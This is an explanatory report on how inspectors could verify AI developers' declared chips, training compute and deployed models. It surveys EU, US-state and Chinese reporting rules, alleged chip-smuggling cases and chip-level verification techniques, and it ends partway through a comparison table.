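# Verifying the AI compute and deployed models that developers report

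## What would inspectors have to check, and why is a list not enough?

Compute verification means checking what AI developers report about their computing hardware, the work they do on it and the models they deploy. It matters to domestic regulators, some of whom already ask for such reports. It would matter more to states that had agreed to limit AI development and wanted proof that the others were complying. The field is young and takes much of its vocabulary from nuclear arms control and computer security. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a long survey of the options, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies the survey covers.

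### Chips, models and units of work

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor built for training or running AI models. It is also called an accelerator or a GPU. Operators mount the chips in servers and wire the servers into a cluster, so that thousands of chips can work on one job. A data centre is the building that houses one or more clusters, along with their power supply and cooling.

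A model consists mostly of weights, the numbers (up to trillions of them) that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training means adjusting those weights using large amounts of data. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually much shorter, to fit it to a task or a manner of answering. Inference is using the model to compute answers, without changing its weights. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit, notes in its *Summary* of a study by its researchers Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart that most chips that can do inference can also do training. An inspector who has identified the chips therefore still does not know what they have been used for.

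Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to make a model, each roughly a single addition or multiplication. A chip-hour is one AI chip available for one hour, whether busy or idle, so 10,000 chips over 90 days give 21.6 million chip-hours. If each chip can do at most 10^15 FLOP a second, about the rating of an H100, and the job uses 40% of that capacity, the total is roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP. At 20%, the same chips would do half as much in the same time. To calculate training compute from hardware, an inspector therefore needs the number of chips, the time and the rate of use.

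The developer, or the company that operates the site, declares its chips, the work they did and the models it runs. An inspector, who may come from a government, an international body or a private auditing firm, then checks the declaration. Baker and colleagues call these two parties the Prover and the Verifier, terms from computer security. They propose that the Prover declare which clusters of thousands of high-end chips it owns and what large-scale work, meaning work lasting several months, it did on them. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, says that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight.

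### Correctness and completeness

Suppose a developer declares three clusters of 8,000 chips each. The declaration is correct if all three exist and hold what the developer claims, and complete if the developer has no other clusters. Inspectors can check correctness by visiting each listed site and counting the chips, but this won't reveal an undeclared cluster. Checking completeness requires evidence from outside the list, in principle about every other place a cluster could be.

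A list is still useful because inspectors can confirm that the right chips are at a site only if they have a record of which chips should be there (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). The US export-control agency, for example, has records of cumulative shipments, but inspectors cannot tell from them what is on site today.

Nuclear inspectors ran into the completeness problem decades ago. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states use their nuclear material peacefully, and from the 1960s it did so mainly by comparing each facility's accounts with what inspectors found there. Richard Hooper, who managed the later reform of the system, wrote in the agency's bulletin, IAEA (2003), that this gave reliable assurance about declared material. But inspectors tacitly assumed that a state's initial report was complete. In the early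 1990s, a secret weapons programme was discovered in Iraq, whose declared material the agency had been inspecting.

The agency responded by seeking information on the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment, short-notice access to every building on a nuclear site, and environmental samples from undeclared locations. It also began to judge a state's programme as a whole instead of one facility at a time. Even so, Hooper held that nobody can settle completeness without a high level of cooperation from the state. South Africa cooperated, and the process succeeded, though it was long and difficult. North Korea cooperated less as problems surfaced, and by 2003 the agency could draw no conclusion about whether the country's initial report was complete. A failed completeness check may leave inspectors with only doubt, without the specific discrepancy that a failed correctness check would give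 them. AI inspectors also could not rely on environmental samples, because computing leaves no residue for a laboratory to find.

For AI, checking completeness means looking for undeclared work on declared clusters and for clusters that the developer never declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to catch undeclared work by recording traffic in and out of a data centre, but treats undeclared hardware as out of scope. It makes sense to separate the two problems because inspectors know the total chip-hours available at a declared cluster and can check whether the declared work accounts for all of them (this is compute accounting). For hardware elsewhere, they have no such total unless they count all the chips in the world.

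The research organisation Epoch AI has attempted such a count from public sources. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the facilities for only 15% of the total. Epoch was looking only for large, visible sites, and a government with customs records and search powers ought to do better, but the gap is still wide. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. For comparison, Baker and colleagues describe frontier AI development as already near the scale of hundreds of thousands of chips in early 2025.

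A correct and complete list also goes out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as deployable now, but very labour-intensive and unable to monitor a site continuously. Inspectors therefore need some other reason to believe that nothing has changed between visits.

### Misleading with true numbers

A developer can mislead inspectors without inventing any figures. It can report an item under another identity (relabelling), report one item as several small or separate ones (splitting), or move an item so that inspectors miss it or count it twice (relocation).

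| | Chips | Training runs | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Relabelling** | A chip carries another chip's serial number. | A developer records a training run as inference. | A developer offers an existing model under a new name. |
| **Splitting** | An operator reports one cluster as four small ones. | A developer reports one long run as several short ones. | A developer lists versions of one model as unrelated models. |
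| **Relocation** | An operator moves chips to a second site before inspectors count there. | A developer does part of a run in a data centre that it rents abroad. | A developer copies the weights to a server outside the declared sites. |

Splitting can help a developer avoid a legal duty that begins at a threshold, and some rules account for this. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) reports that a US chip-export rule of November 2026 applies its limit to a single data centre or across linked ones. Relocation has a nuclear precedent that the IAEA calls borrowing, in which an operator moves material between facilities to cover a shortfall during an inspection. The agency counters this by evaluating across facilities. Relabelling has already come up in court, where US prosecutors allege that AI chip smugglers showed inspectors dummy servers with copied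 serial-number stickers.

The manipulations are harder to catch for models than for chips because models are easy to copy. A chip can be in only one place at a time, so if two sites claim the same one, inspectors who count at both on the same day will find one chip missing. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a single disk drive and costs almost nothing to copy. Even if inspectors find every copy at the declared sites, they can't put an upper limit on the number elsewhere. The useful check is therefore whether the model running at a site is the declared one or a descendant of it. Location matters only when somebody wants to serve a copied model to millions of users, because that takes a large number of chips.

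### Why inspectors start with compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the properties that make compute attractive to regulators. Large-scale AI work needs thousands of specialised chips in buildings that draw a lot of power, so outsiders can detect it. Suppliers can refuse to provide chips, but trained models, data and algorithms are much harder to withhold. Chips and their output are countable. Finally, few firms make the chips. According to the UN board, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory in these chips, and only ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines used to make the most advanced chips.

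Baker and colleagues preferred that inspectors account for chips rather than electricity or algorithms. Electricity has so many other uses that accounting for all of it would mean examining a lot of ordinary business activity. Algorithms, like data, take up so little space that searching for them would have to be far more intrusive.

What a compute figure measures, though, is effort, and a regulator mostly cares about ability. MIRI calls training compute a useful but imperfect proxy. One trouble is that algorithms improve, so the same number of FLOP buys a more capable model each year. Another is that some ways of gaining ability hardly appear in the figure at all. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) examines four:

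- Fine-tuning can add abilities after the main training run has ended.
- Distillation trains a new model on the outputs of an older one, and the new model's total may leave out the computing that made its teacher.
- Model expansion enlarges an already trained model, which saves starting again from nothing.
- Extra computing at inference lets a finished model work longer on each question and adds nothing to its training total.

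Existing estimates of how much training compute these techniques save are uncertain because they come from experiments that weren't designed to measure the savings. A developer could use any of the four openly and still report its training compute exactly. Baker and colleagues accept that even if inspectors can prove a model used fewer than some number of operations, someone has to show separately that the limit addresses the danger.

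### Disclosure against secrecy

Developers least want to hand over the evidence that would settle most of these matters. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, a full declaration of use includes the model's weights, its training and usage data, and the training code, which together are most of what an AI company has to sell. A declaration of ownership, which lists clusters and their locations, is less sensitive, but an enemy could use it to choose targets. Baker and colleagues reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The UN board is more concerned, and describes a "transparency-security tradeoff" in which basic facts such as location or computing capacity may reveal other secrets.

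The usual proposal is to run the inspector's tests on the developer's material without letting the inspector see it. Confidential Computing, a security feature of some recent AI chips, works roughly like this. Both sides encrypt their data and release it only to a program that both have read beforehand. The chip runs the program and outputs a small result, perhaps only a pass or a fail, with a digital signature to show which program produced it. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted a version with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined. It is too early to rely on the feature heavily, because Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break current implementations, and the UN board doubts that it would withstand attacks by every state.

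Secrecy also makes the manipulations in the table easier. An inspector who is allowed to see only summaries has to rely on the developer's labels, and the summary of a renamed training run can raise no suspicion.

### The questions, in order

Inspectors can gather several kinds of evidence at once, but their conclusions depend on one another. For example, they can't judge whether the declared work fills a cluster's hours without knowing how many chips the cluster has. A developer with something to hide will also exploit whichever question inspectors answer worst, so Baker and colleagues treat an inspection system as about as strong as its weakest part. They add that a developer could split a violation by doing a little undeclared work at a known site and a little at a hidden one. Each amount could stay under its limit while the total is a large violation. They suggest leaving a margin, for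 instance by setting each limit at half the size that matters.

An inspection would have to establish, in this order:

1. whether the declared chips are genuine, are at the declared sites, and stay there;
2. whether each declared training run used the amount of computing that the developer reports;
3. whether the declared work accounts for all the chip-hours at those sites, and was the kind of work declared;
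4. whether chips, sites or parts of training runs exist that nobody has declared;
5. which models the developer is running, and whether each is the model that its name implies;
6. whether the answers fit together, so that the chips could have done the work and the work could have produced the models.

Checking whether a model is safe or lawful to deploy is a separate examination. Inspectors can begin it only once they know they have the right model, because a developer could otherwise submit a weaker one for testing.

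## What must developers report today, and who may check it?

Among the European Union, the United States and China, only the EU now legally requires developers to report how much compute they used to train a model. Three American states use training compute to decide which developers their laws cover, but they don't collect the figure. China has no compute threshold. It requires companies to file their public AI services with the government, and officials can demand details of the training data. The EU also gives its regulator the widest access to models, although its law doesn't clearly let inspectors into the data centres where developers trained them.

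### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The provider, meaning the company that puts the model on the EU market under its own name, must keep a technical file on it. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), an outside study for the Commission's research centre, the file must include the computational resources used in training (for example, as a number of FLOP), the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. The provider doesn't have to send the file unprompted, but must supply it if the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules,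 asks.

The European Commission's text of *Article 51* presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and classes it as posing systemic risk, roughly a risk of serious harm across the EU. *Article 52* requires the provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it, and to include the information needed to show that the threshold has been or will be met. In the earlier example of 10,000 chips running at 40% of capacity, training would cross 10^25 FLOP after about 29 days.

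Most providers will know well before then, because developers plan training carefully and allocate chips upfront, as Recital 112 of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) notes. Under the Commission's guidelines, a notification may fall due before training is complete, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). But the law names no particular moment. Erben and colleagues considered six, from infrastructure planning (3 to 12 months before training) to the end of the run. They recommended the point at which the developer commits its chips, between a few days and two weeks before training begins, because by then it has a reliable estimate and hasn't yet used most of the computing.

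They would also have the provider submit the cluster's specifications, the expected rate of use, the method behind the estimate, and the shortest and longest durations it plans for. An inspector could later compare each of these with what happened at the site. This is only a recommendation, and it fits less well if a developer trains its model continuously, with no single moment of commitment.

The threshold applies to cumulative compute, so a developer can't reset the total by dividing its training into stages. The rule is less clear when another company does the later training. In the Commission's view, a company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, and even then it has to document only the modification. If the original took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, a second company could add nearly 10^25 without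 taking on a provider's duties, and an inspector tracing the model's history might find no EU file for that stage.

A developer that under-reports its compute may still face the stricter rules. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk because of its capabilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Providers can also argue that a model above the compute threshold poses no systemic risk.

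The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of the general-purpose models it classes as posing systemic risk, subject to trade-secret protection. This is the nearest thing in EU law to a public inventory of general-purpose models, but it covers only that class. The rules also leave a gap for older models, because providers that put them on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

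### What the EU can examine

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents, evaluate models, demand corrective steps and issue fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. *Article 91*, in the European Commission's text, lets the office request the technical file and any additional information needed to assess compliance. That seems broad enough to include the chip counts, running times and rates of use from which a compute figure is calculated. A provider that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its global annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

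If the documents are insufficient, *Article 92*, in the same European Commission text, lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself after consulting the European AI Board, on which the member states sit. It can also do this to investigate systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies how much access the Commission may request:

- the model's source code and weights;
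- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while evaluators interact with it;
- any access that the provider gives its own employees.

The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity. It can appoint outside experts, after considering any contracts they have had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, so there has been little time to see how these powers work in practice.

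These powers look better suited to checking models than to checking compute. With the weights and access to the hosting system, evaluators could test whether the model that customers use has those weights. Evidence about a finished training run is more likely to be in chip logs and billing records, possibly at a cloud company. The regulation mentions the infrastructure for hosting a model but not the cluster that trained it.

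The Act does provide for inspections of premises under Article 75a, which Mondaq describes as applying to certain AI systems (products built on models) that the AI Office supervises directly. Mondaq describes no equivalent for the models themselves, and neither Article 91 nor Article 92 mentions entering a building. A Commission official who doubted a declared chip count would therefore have to ask for more documents or find another legal basis for an inspection.

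### The first EU requests

The AI Office first used its powers in late August 2026, when it requested information from providers of general-purpose AI models. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is more plausible because Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, and 29 August was a Saturday.

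The requests' title, "Simple request for information", could wrongly suggest that answering is optional. According to Mondaq, a company need not answer a simple request under the rules for AI systems. Article 91 has no such exception for models and states that the provider "shall supply the information requested".

Mondaq divides the requests into two groups. One covered safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training content. The technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed the requests but did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was still reviewing the replies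 in October, that the recipients included Chinese companies, and that a request does not imply a violation.

None of these accounts mentions a question about training compute, but the requests are not public, so they may have included one. Mätzler does say that the AI Office now expects providers to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for systemic risk, and compute is the main numerical criterion.

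### The United States: a threshold without a figure

For a little over a year, the US federal government imposed a broader reporting duty than the EU's. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies to report on the training of models above 10^26 FLOP. As Erben and colleagues describe, it also required them to report the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical capacity above 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly that of 100,000 H100s. A third provision would have made American cloud companies identify foreign customers who trained highly capable models on their chips. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, and no federal replacement for the reporting duty is known as of December 2026. The export rule of November 2026 concerns access to American chips from abroad.

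The states have kept the threshold of 10^26 operations. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than that number. The total includes operations used for later fine-tuning and other material modifications by the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including the revenue of companies under common control, have further duties, so a developer can't avoid these duties by splitting into subsidiaries.

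When a developer releases a frontier model, it must publish a report giving the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments. The report does not have to include the amount of compute, even for large developers. The developer in the earlier example, whose training run used about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, would have to notify the Commission but would not have to publish any of these reports.

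California's law therefore depends on a number that only the developer sees. If a company calculates that its model fell just short of 10^26, it doesn't have to file anything or share the calculation. The law forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but this does little when a company has made no statement. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and confidential risk summaries, but the law doesn't set up a programme for it to inspect models or training records. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but must keep the full version for five years.

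The legislators evidently saw the problem, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must also consider whether outsiders could verify which developers the law covers.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same 10^26 definition and applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state, according to IRMI, a publisher on risk and insurance. Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models* explains that incident reports go to the state's Department of Financial Services, where a new office will administer the law. Earlier drafts included third-party audits, but the final version dropped them, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations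 (RAISE Act)*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that the department has broad power to make and enforce rules, so it may demand more evidence later.

Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. The law closely follows the other two states' definitions and thresholds, but it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls SB 315 the first state law to require such audits. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*). The law also sets rules on the auditor's access, on keeping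 records and on publishing results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reporting to independent verification. That is fair, but the verification is limited. The auditor checks whether a covered developer has complied with the law, which doesn't require it to report compute. A developer that wrongly puts itself below the threshold will never hire an auditor. To use a distinction from nuclear inspection, the audits can test whether declarations are correct but not whether they are complete.

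On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, the Associated Press reported that month. The government can't enforce the accord in court, and press accounts of its terms mention no duty to report compute figures or lists of models.

### China: filing the service

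China's rules apply to public AI services, whatever the size of the training run. Article 17 of the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (2023) requires providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes lists of the services that have completed its filing process, which gives outsiders a partial inventory.

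Article 19 of the Measures allows the authorities to inspect a service. The provider must then give technical help and explain the sources, scale and types of its training data, its labelling rules, and how its algorithms work. Knowing the scale of the data can help an official estimate the training compute, but the Measures don't require the provider to report total compute.

### Models that a developer keeps to itself

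A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it. Most of these laws start to apply to a model when it is released, so they cover internally used models unevenly.

In the EU, the duties apply to providers that place a model on the market. The Commission's guidelines extend them to internal use in two cases: when the model is essential to a product or service for others, and when its use affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that only helps the developer's own researchers probably fits neither case. The early notification described above doesn't cover such a model either, because the Commission's guidance limits it to models that a developer intends to put on the EU market.

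California's SB 53 reaches further here. A company becomes a frontier developer once it starts training a model for which it intends to use more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Illinois requires similar summaries, which go to its emergency management agency, according to the Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026). California's summaries don't have to list every internal model, and SB 53 exempts them from public-records requests. China's Measures exclude models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China.

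| Regime | Trigger | Compute figure | Models reported | Internal-only models | Who may examine evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | General-purpose model; stricter duties above 10^25 FLOP | In the technical file, on request; evidence to the Commission above 10^25 | Each systemic-risk model, to the Commission | Mostly outside | The Commission and experts it appoints: documents, weights, hosting systems |
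| **California SB 53** | Above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | No | Each released frontier model, in a public report | Risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services | No inspection programme |
| **New York RAISE Act** (January 2027) | Above 10^26 operations | No | Released frontier models, in public reports | Law extends to models developed in the state | Department of Financial Services, under rules it may write |
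| **Illinois SB 315** (January 2027) | Closely follows California | No | Released frontier models, in public reports | Risk summaries to the emergency management agency | Independent auditor, yearly from 2028 |
| **White House accord** | Signing | None known | None known | Unclear | External auditor, voluntary |
| **China's Interim Measures** | Public service that could influence opinion | No | Each service, filed with the authorities | Outside | The authorities: training data and algorithms |

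### Has anyone verified a figure?

No public authority is known to have independently verified a developer's reported training compute. The European Commission could be the first to do so, since it can request both the figure and the data behind it. Erben and colleagues think it highly feasible for the Commission to compare a provider's estimate with estimates made by other methods. They concede that this would not detect fraud, because all the inputs come from the provider. To verify the figure directly, the regulator or a third party it trusts would need access to the hardware.

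Cloud companies could supply more independent evidence, since they record how many chips a customer rents and for how long. But Erben and colleagues estimate that about 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would have to enforce EU law abroad or get help from other governments, especially the United States. They suggest starting with a voluntary scheme in which a developer asks its cloud company for the records and submits them as proof. This evidence would be weaker if the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group.

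The Commission depends more on tips to find models that nobody has declared. The AI Office has opened channels for whistleblowers, general complaints and companies that build products on other firms' models. An employee who knows that a training run was larger than the developer documented could report it through the whistleblower channel, and the Commission could then use Article 91 to demand the records.

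## How can inspectors count chips when labels can be swapped?

An inspector at a declared site usually starts by reading serial numbers off the servers and comparing them with a list. The smugglers with dummy servers, mentioned earlier, allegedly prepared for this check.

### Dummy servers in a warehouse

In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people linked to Supermicro, an American server maker, with conspiring to send servers containing restricted Nvidia chips to China. They were Wally Liaw, a co-founder, Steven Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office, and Willy Sun, a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, supposedly for its own use. Prosecutors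 say the group had a logistics firm repack servers in unmarked boxes and send them on to China. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025.

With the real servers gone, the defendants allegedly filled rented storage with thousands of non-working replicas. Supermicro's compliance staff audited one warehouse in August 2025. Later, before a US Department of Commerce inspection, Sun and a broker allegedly unpacked some of the same replicas, used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto them and their boxes, and repacked everything. The Justice Department calls this an attempt to pass the inspection, which leaves open whether it worked.

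The inspection took place in December 2025, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors also allege that Chang helped manage the auditors' access and arranged for a "friendly" auditor. They say he helped produce false leases so that the buyer would seem to have enough data-centre space for everything it had ordered.

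Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The newspaper still attributes its account of the dummy servers to the indictment, so those details are best treated as allegations. Liaw denies the charges, Chang has not appeared in court, and Supermicro is not a defendant, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). In a separate case, Taiwan had indicted nine more people over smuggled Nvidia B300 chips by October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.

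An inspector who counts Nvidia labels would count too many chips in the Supermicro warehouse, but relabelling can also make the count too low. In a separate case, US prosecutors charged a New York resident with hiring workers to replace the Nvidia labels on real chips with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". An undercover agent watched the relabelling in a New Jersey warehouse in May 2025, and federal agents seized more than $30 million worth of equipment the next day, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*.

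### The Megaspeed dispute

US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. US and Singaporean officers checked its premises in person in June 2025, according to The News International's *Singapore doubles down on Megaspeed investigation*. The company says inspections and reviews by US and Malaysian authorities, and by Nvidia, found no evidence of illicit transfers, as reported in CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*.

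Malaysia rejects its part in that account, with its trade ministry saying it "has never cleared" the company and that its visits to data centres were routine monitoring, according to CNA's *Malaysia says probing Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion*. On 23 November 2026 the US moved to blacklist Megaspeed and six related firms, citing the risk of diversion. Singapore is still investigating and trying to establish who ended up using the chips, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*.

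Earlier that month, Megaspeed hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips. It did not disclose how many chips it owns or what the US inspectors had examined, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Without those details, outsiders can't judge the earlier checks. If the law firm counts only the chips that Megaspeed presents, it can't discover that any are missing. It would have to look in the racks for the chips listed in Nvidia's sales records, and identify them by a more reliable test than reading their labels.

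### A key inside the chip

Chip makers often burn a serial number into the chip as well as printing it on the outside, as Shavit notes in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a proposal for policing large training runs by inspecting chips. An inspector can read the burned-in number through software, which rules out a replica with nothing inside. But the number isn't secret, and the inspector reads it through the operator's computer, which the operator could program to display any number.

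A better check relies on a secret that never leaves the chip:

1. At the factory, the chip generates a secret key and a matching public key. The maker signs a certificate linking the public key to the chip's model and serial number.
2. During the inspection, the inspector sends the chip a new random number.
3. The chip signs that number with its secret key and returns the signature, together with a description of the software it is running.
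4. The inspector checks the signature with the chip's public key, and the certificate with the maker's.

Inspectors could check a chip's identity through attestation, in which they send the chip a random number and it signs the number with a secret key built into its hardware. A replica with a genuine sticker fails because it has no key. The operator can't replay an old answer because the number changes every time. Nvidia's data-centre chips have had such keys since the H100, mainly so that customers can use Confidential Computing. Inspectors could send challenges to a whole cluster over its network in minutes.

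A valid signature proves that a device holding the key has just answered, but not that the key is still only in the original chip. Confirming that the device is in the server in front of the inspector takes a separate location check. Shavit writes that hardware security specialists generally expect that an attacker with unlimited physical access can undermine a chip's attestation, and a chip's owner has that access. But most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide from a later examination, especially if the maker has added tamper-evident packaging.

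Shavit therefore combines remote checks with hands-on examination of a sample of chips. This is sensible, but its reliability depends on how well the examiners can find damage. Inspectors can measure that by hiring skilled attackers to alter chips and counting how many get past the examiners.

The inspector must also trust the chip's maker, which could keep copies of keys or certify devices that it shouldn't. This is awkward between rival states, because Chinese inspectors would have to trust Nvidia's certificates and American inspectors Huawei's. Shavit notes that a maker could collude with the owner and hide a back door in the firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip.

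One remedy is to publish the design of the "root of trust", the small part of a chip that holds the key and checks the first software to load. Google's OpenTitan project has produced an open design, and Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to use another, called Caliptra. A suspicious government can then look for flaws in the published design, but somebody still has to confirm that the factory followed it.

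### Fingerprints from manufacturing

No two chips are exactly alike. For example, when certain memory cells receive power, each settles at 0 or 1 depending on tiny differences between its transistors. Most cells settle the same way every time, so the pattern can identify the chip, much like a fingerprint. Engineers call a circuit that uses such differences a physical unclonable function.

Suppose an inspector records the start-up values of 1,000 memory cells on a chip. On a later visit, the same chip might differ in about 100 of them because of electrical noise. A different chip would differ in about 500, since each cell has an even chance of matching. The inspector could accept a chip as the original if it has fewer than 250 differences. If the cells behave independently, both averages are almost 16 standard deviations from that limit, so mistakes would be extremely rare. Real cells are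 not fully independent, and they change with age and temperature, so the margin would be smaller.

Inspectors can take the first measurement themselves, so they needn't rely on the maker's records as they would with a key. They still have to trust the circuit that reads the cells, and the maker would have to give them a way to use it. Researchers have also learned to predict the responses of some designs after seeing enough earlier responses.

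A match shows that the chip is the one inspectors measured before. It doesn't show that the chip was a genuine H100 in the first place, so inspectors need other proof of that when they first measure it, ideally at the factory.

### A test that a replica can't pass

The simplest way to expose a non-working replica is to switch it on and give it a computation to run. Matrix multiplication is a good choice because AI chips do it very quickly and checking the answer takes far less computing than finding it.

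Multiplying two matrices of whole numbers, A and B, each with 50,000 rows and columns, takes about 2 × 50,000³, or 2.5 × 10^14, operations. When the server returns its answer C, the inspector picks a random list r of 50,000 zeros and ones and tests whether A(Br) equals Cr. This takes about 1.5 × 10^10 operations, which a laptop can do in seconds. A wrong answer passes each test at most half the time, so the chance that it passes 20 such tests is below one in a million. This method, called Freivalds' algorithm, dates from the 1970s.

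A chip that does 10^15 operations a second would finish one multiplication in a quarter of a second, which is too short to time reliably. The inspector could instead assign 1,000 multiplications in a row, with each answer determining the next pair of matrices, and check a random selection of the answers. The chip would need at least 250 seconds, and a chip a third as fast would need at least 750 seconds.

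Inspectors have to test all the chips at a site at the same time, with different numbers for each chip. Otherwise one working chip could produce the answers for the others in turn. Inspectors also have to control the network cables, so that hardware elsewhere can't compute the answers. If they do both, a pass proves that the site has at least the declared amount of working hardware, and nobody has to trust a chip maker. The test doesn't identify individual chips, so inspectors would run it together with the key challenge.

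Servers still in their boxes are harder to test. A server with eight H100s draws around 10 kilowatts, so a warehouse would need a test bench with its own power and cooling, and inspectors could test only a sample. Testing a sample would have been enough to expose the alleged Supermicro scheme, because trying to start a single replica would have revealed it.

### Seals and cameras

Once inspectors have confirmed that a server is genuine, they can seal its case or rack to avoid repeating the work on every visit. The seal must break if anyone opens the case or rack. Each seal also needs a random pattern that inspectors photograph when they attach it and check against the photograph later, since a sticker with only a number could be swapped for a copy. Cameras at the doors can show whether anyone has taken a server out.

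Seals and cameras preserve the result of an earlier check, even if it was wrong. If an inspector has accepted a replica, an intact seal proves only that the same replica is still there. Inspectors also have to trust whoever made and installed the equipment. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and the broker preparing the replicas, according to the Justice Department, but such footage helps an inspector only if she gets it before signing off on the count. Inspectors would want to own the cameras, have the images signed, and require a recount after any gap in the recording.

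| Check | What a pass proves | Whom or what inspectors must trust | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Serial label** | Someone attached that label | The operator | Whether there is a chip at all |
| **Key challenge** | A device with the chip's key has just answered | The chip's maker, and the chip's resistance to tampering | Where the device is |
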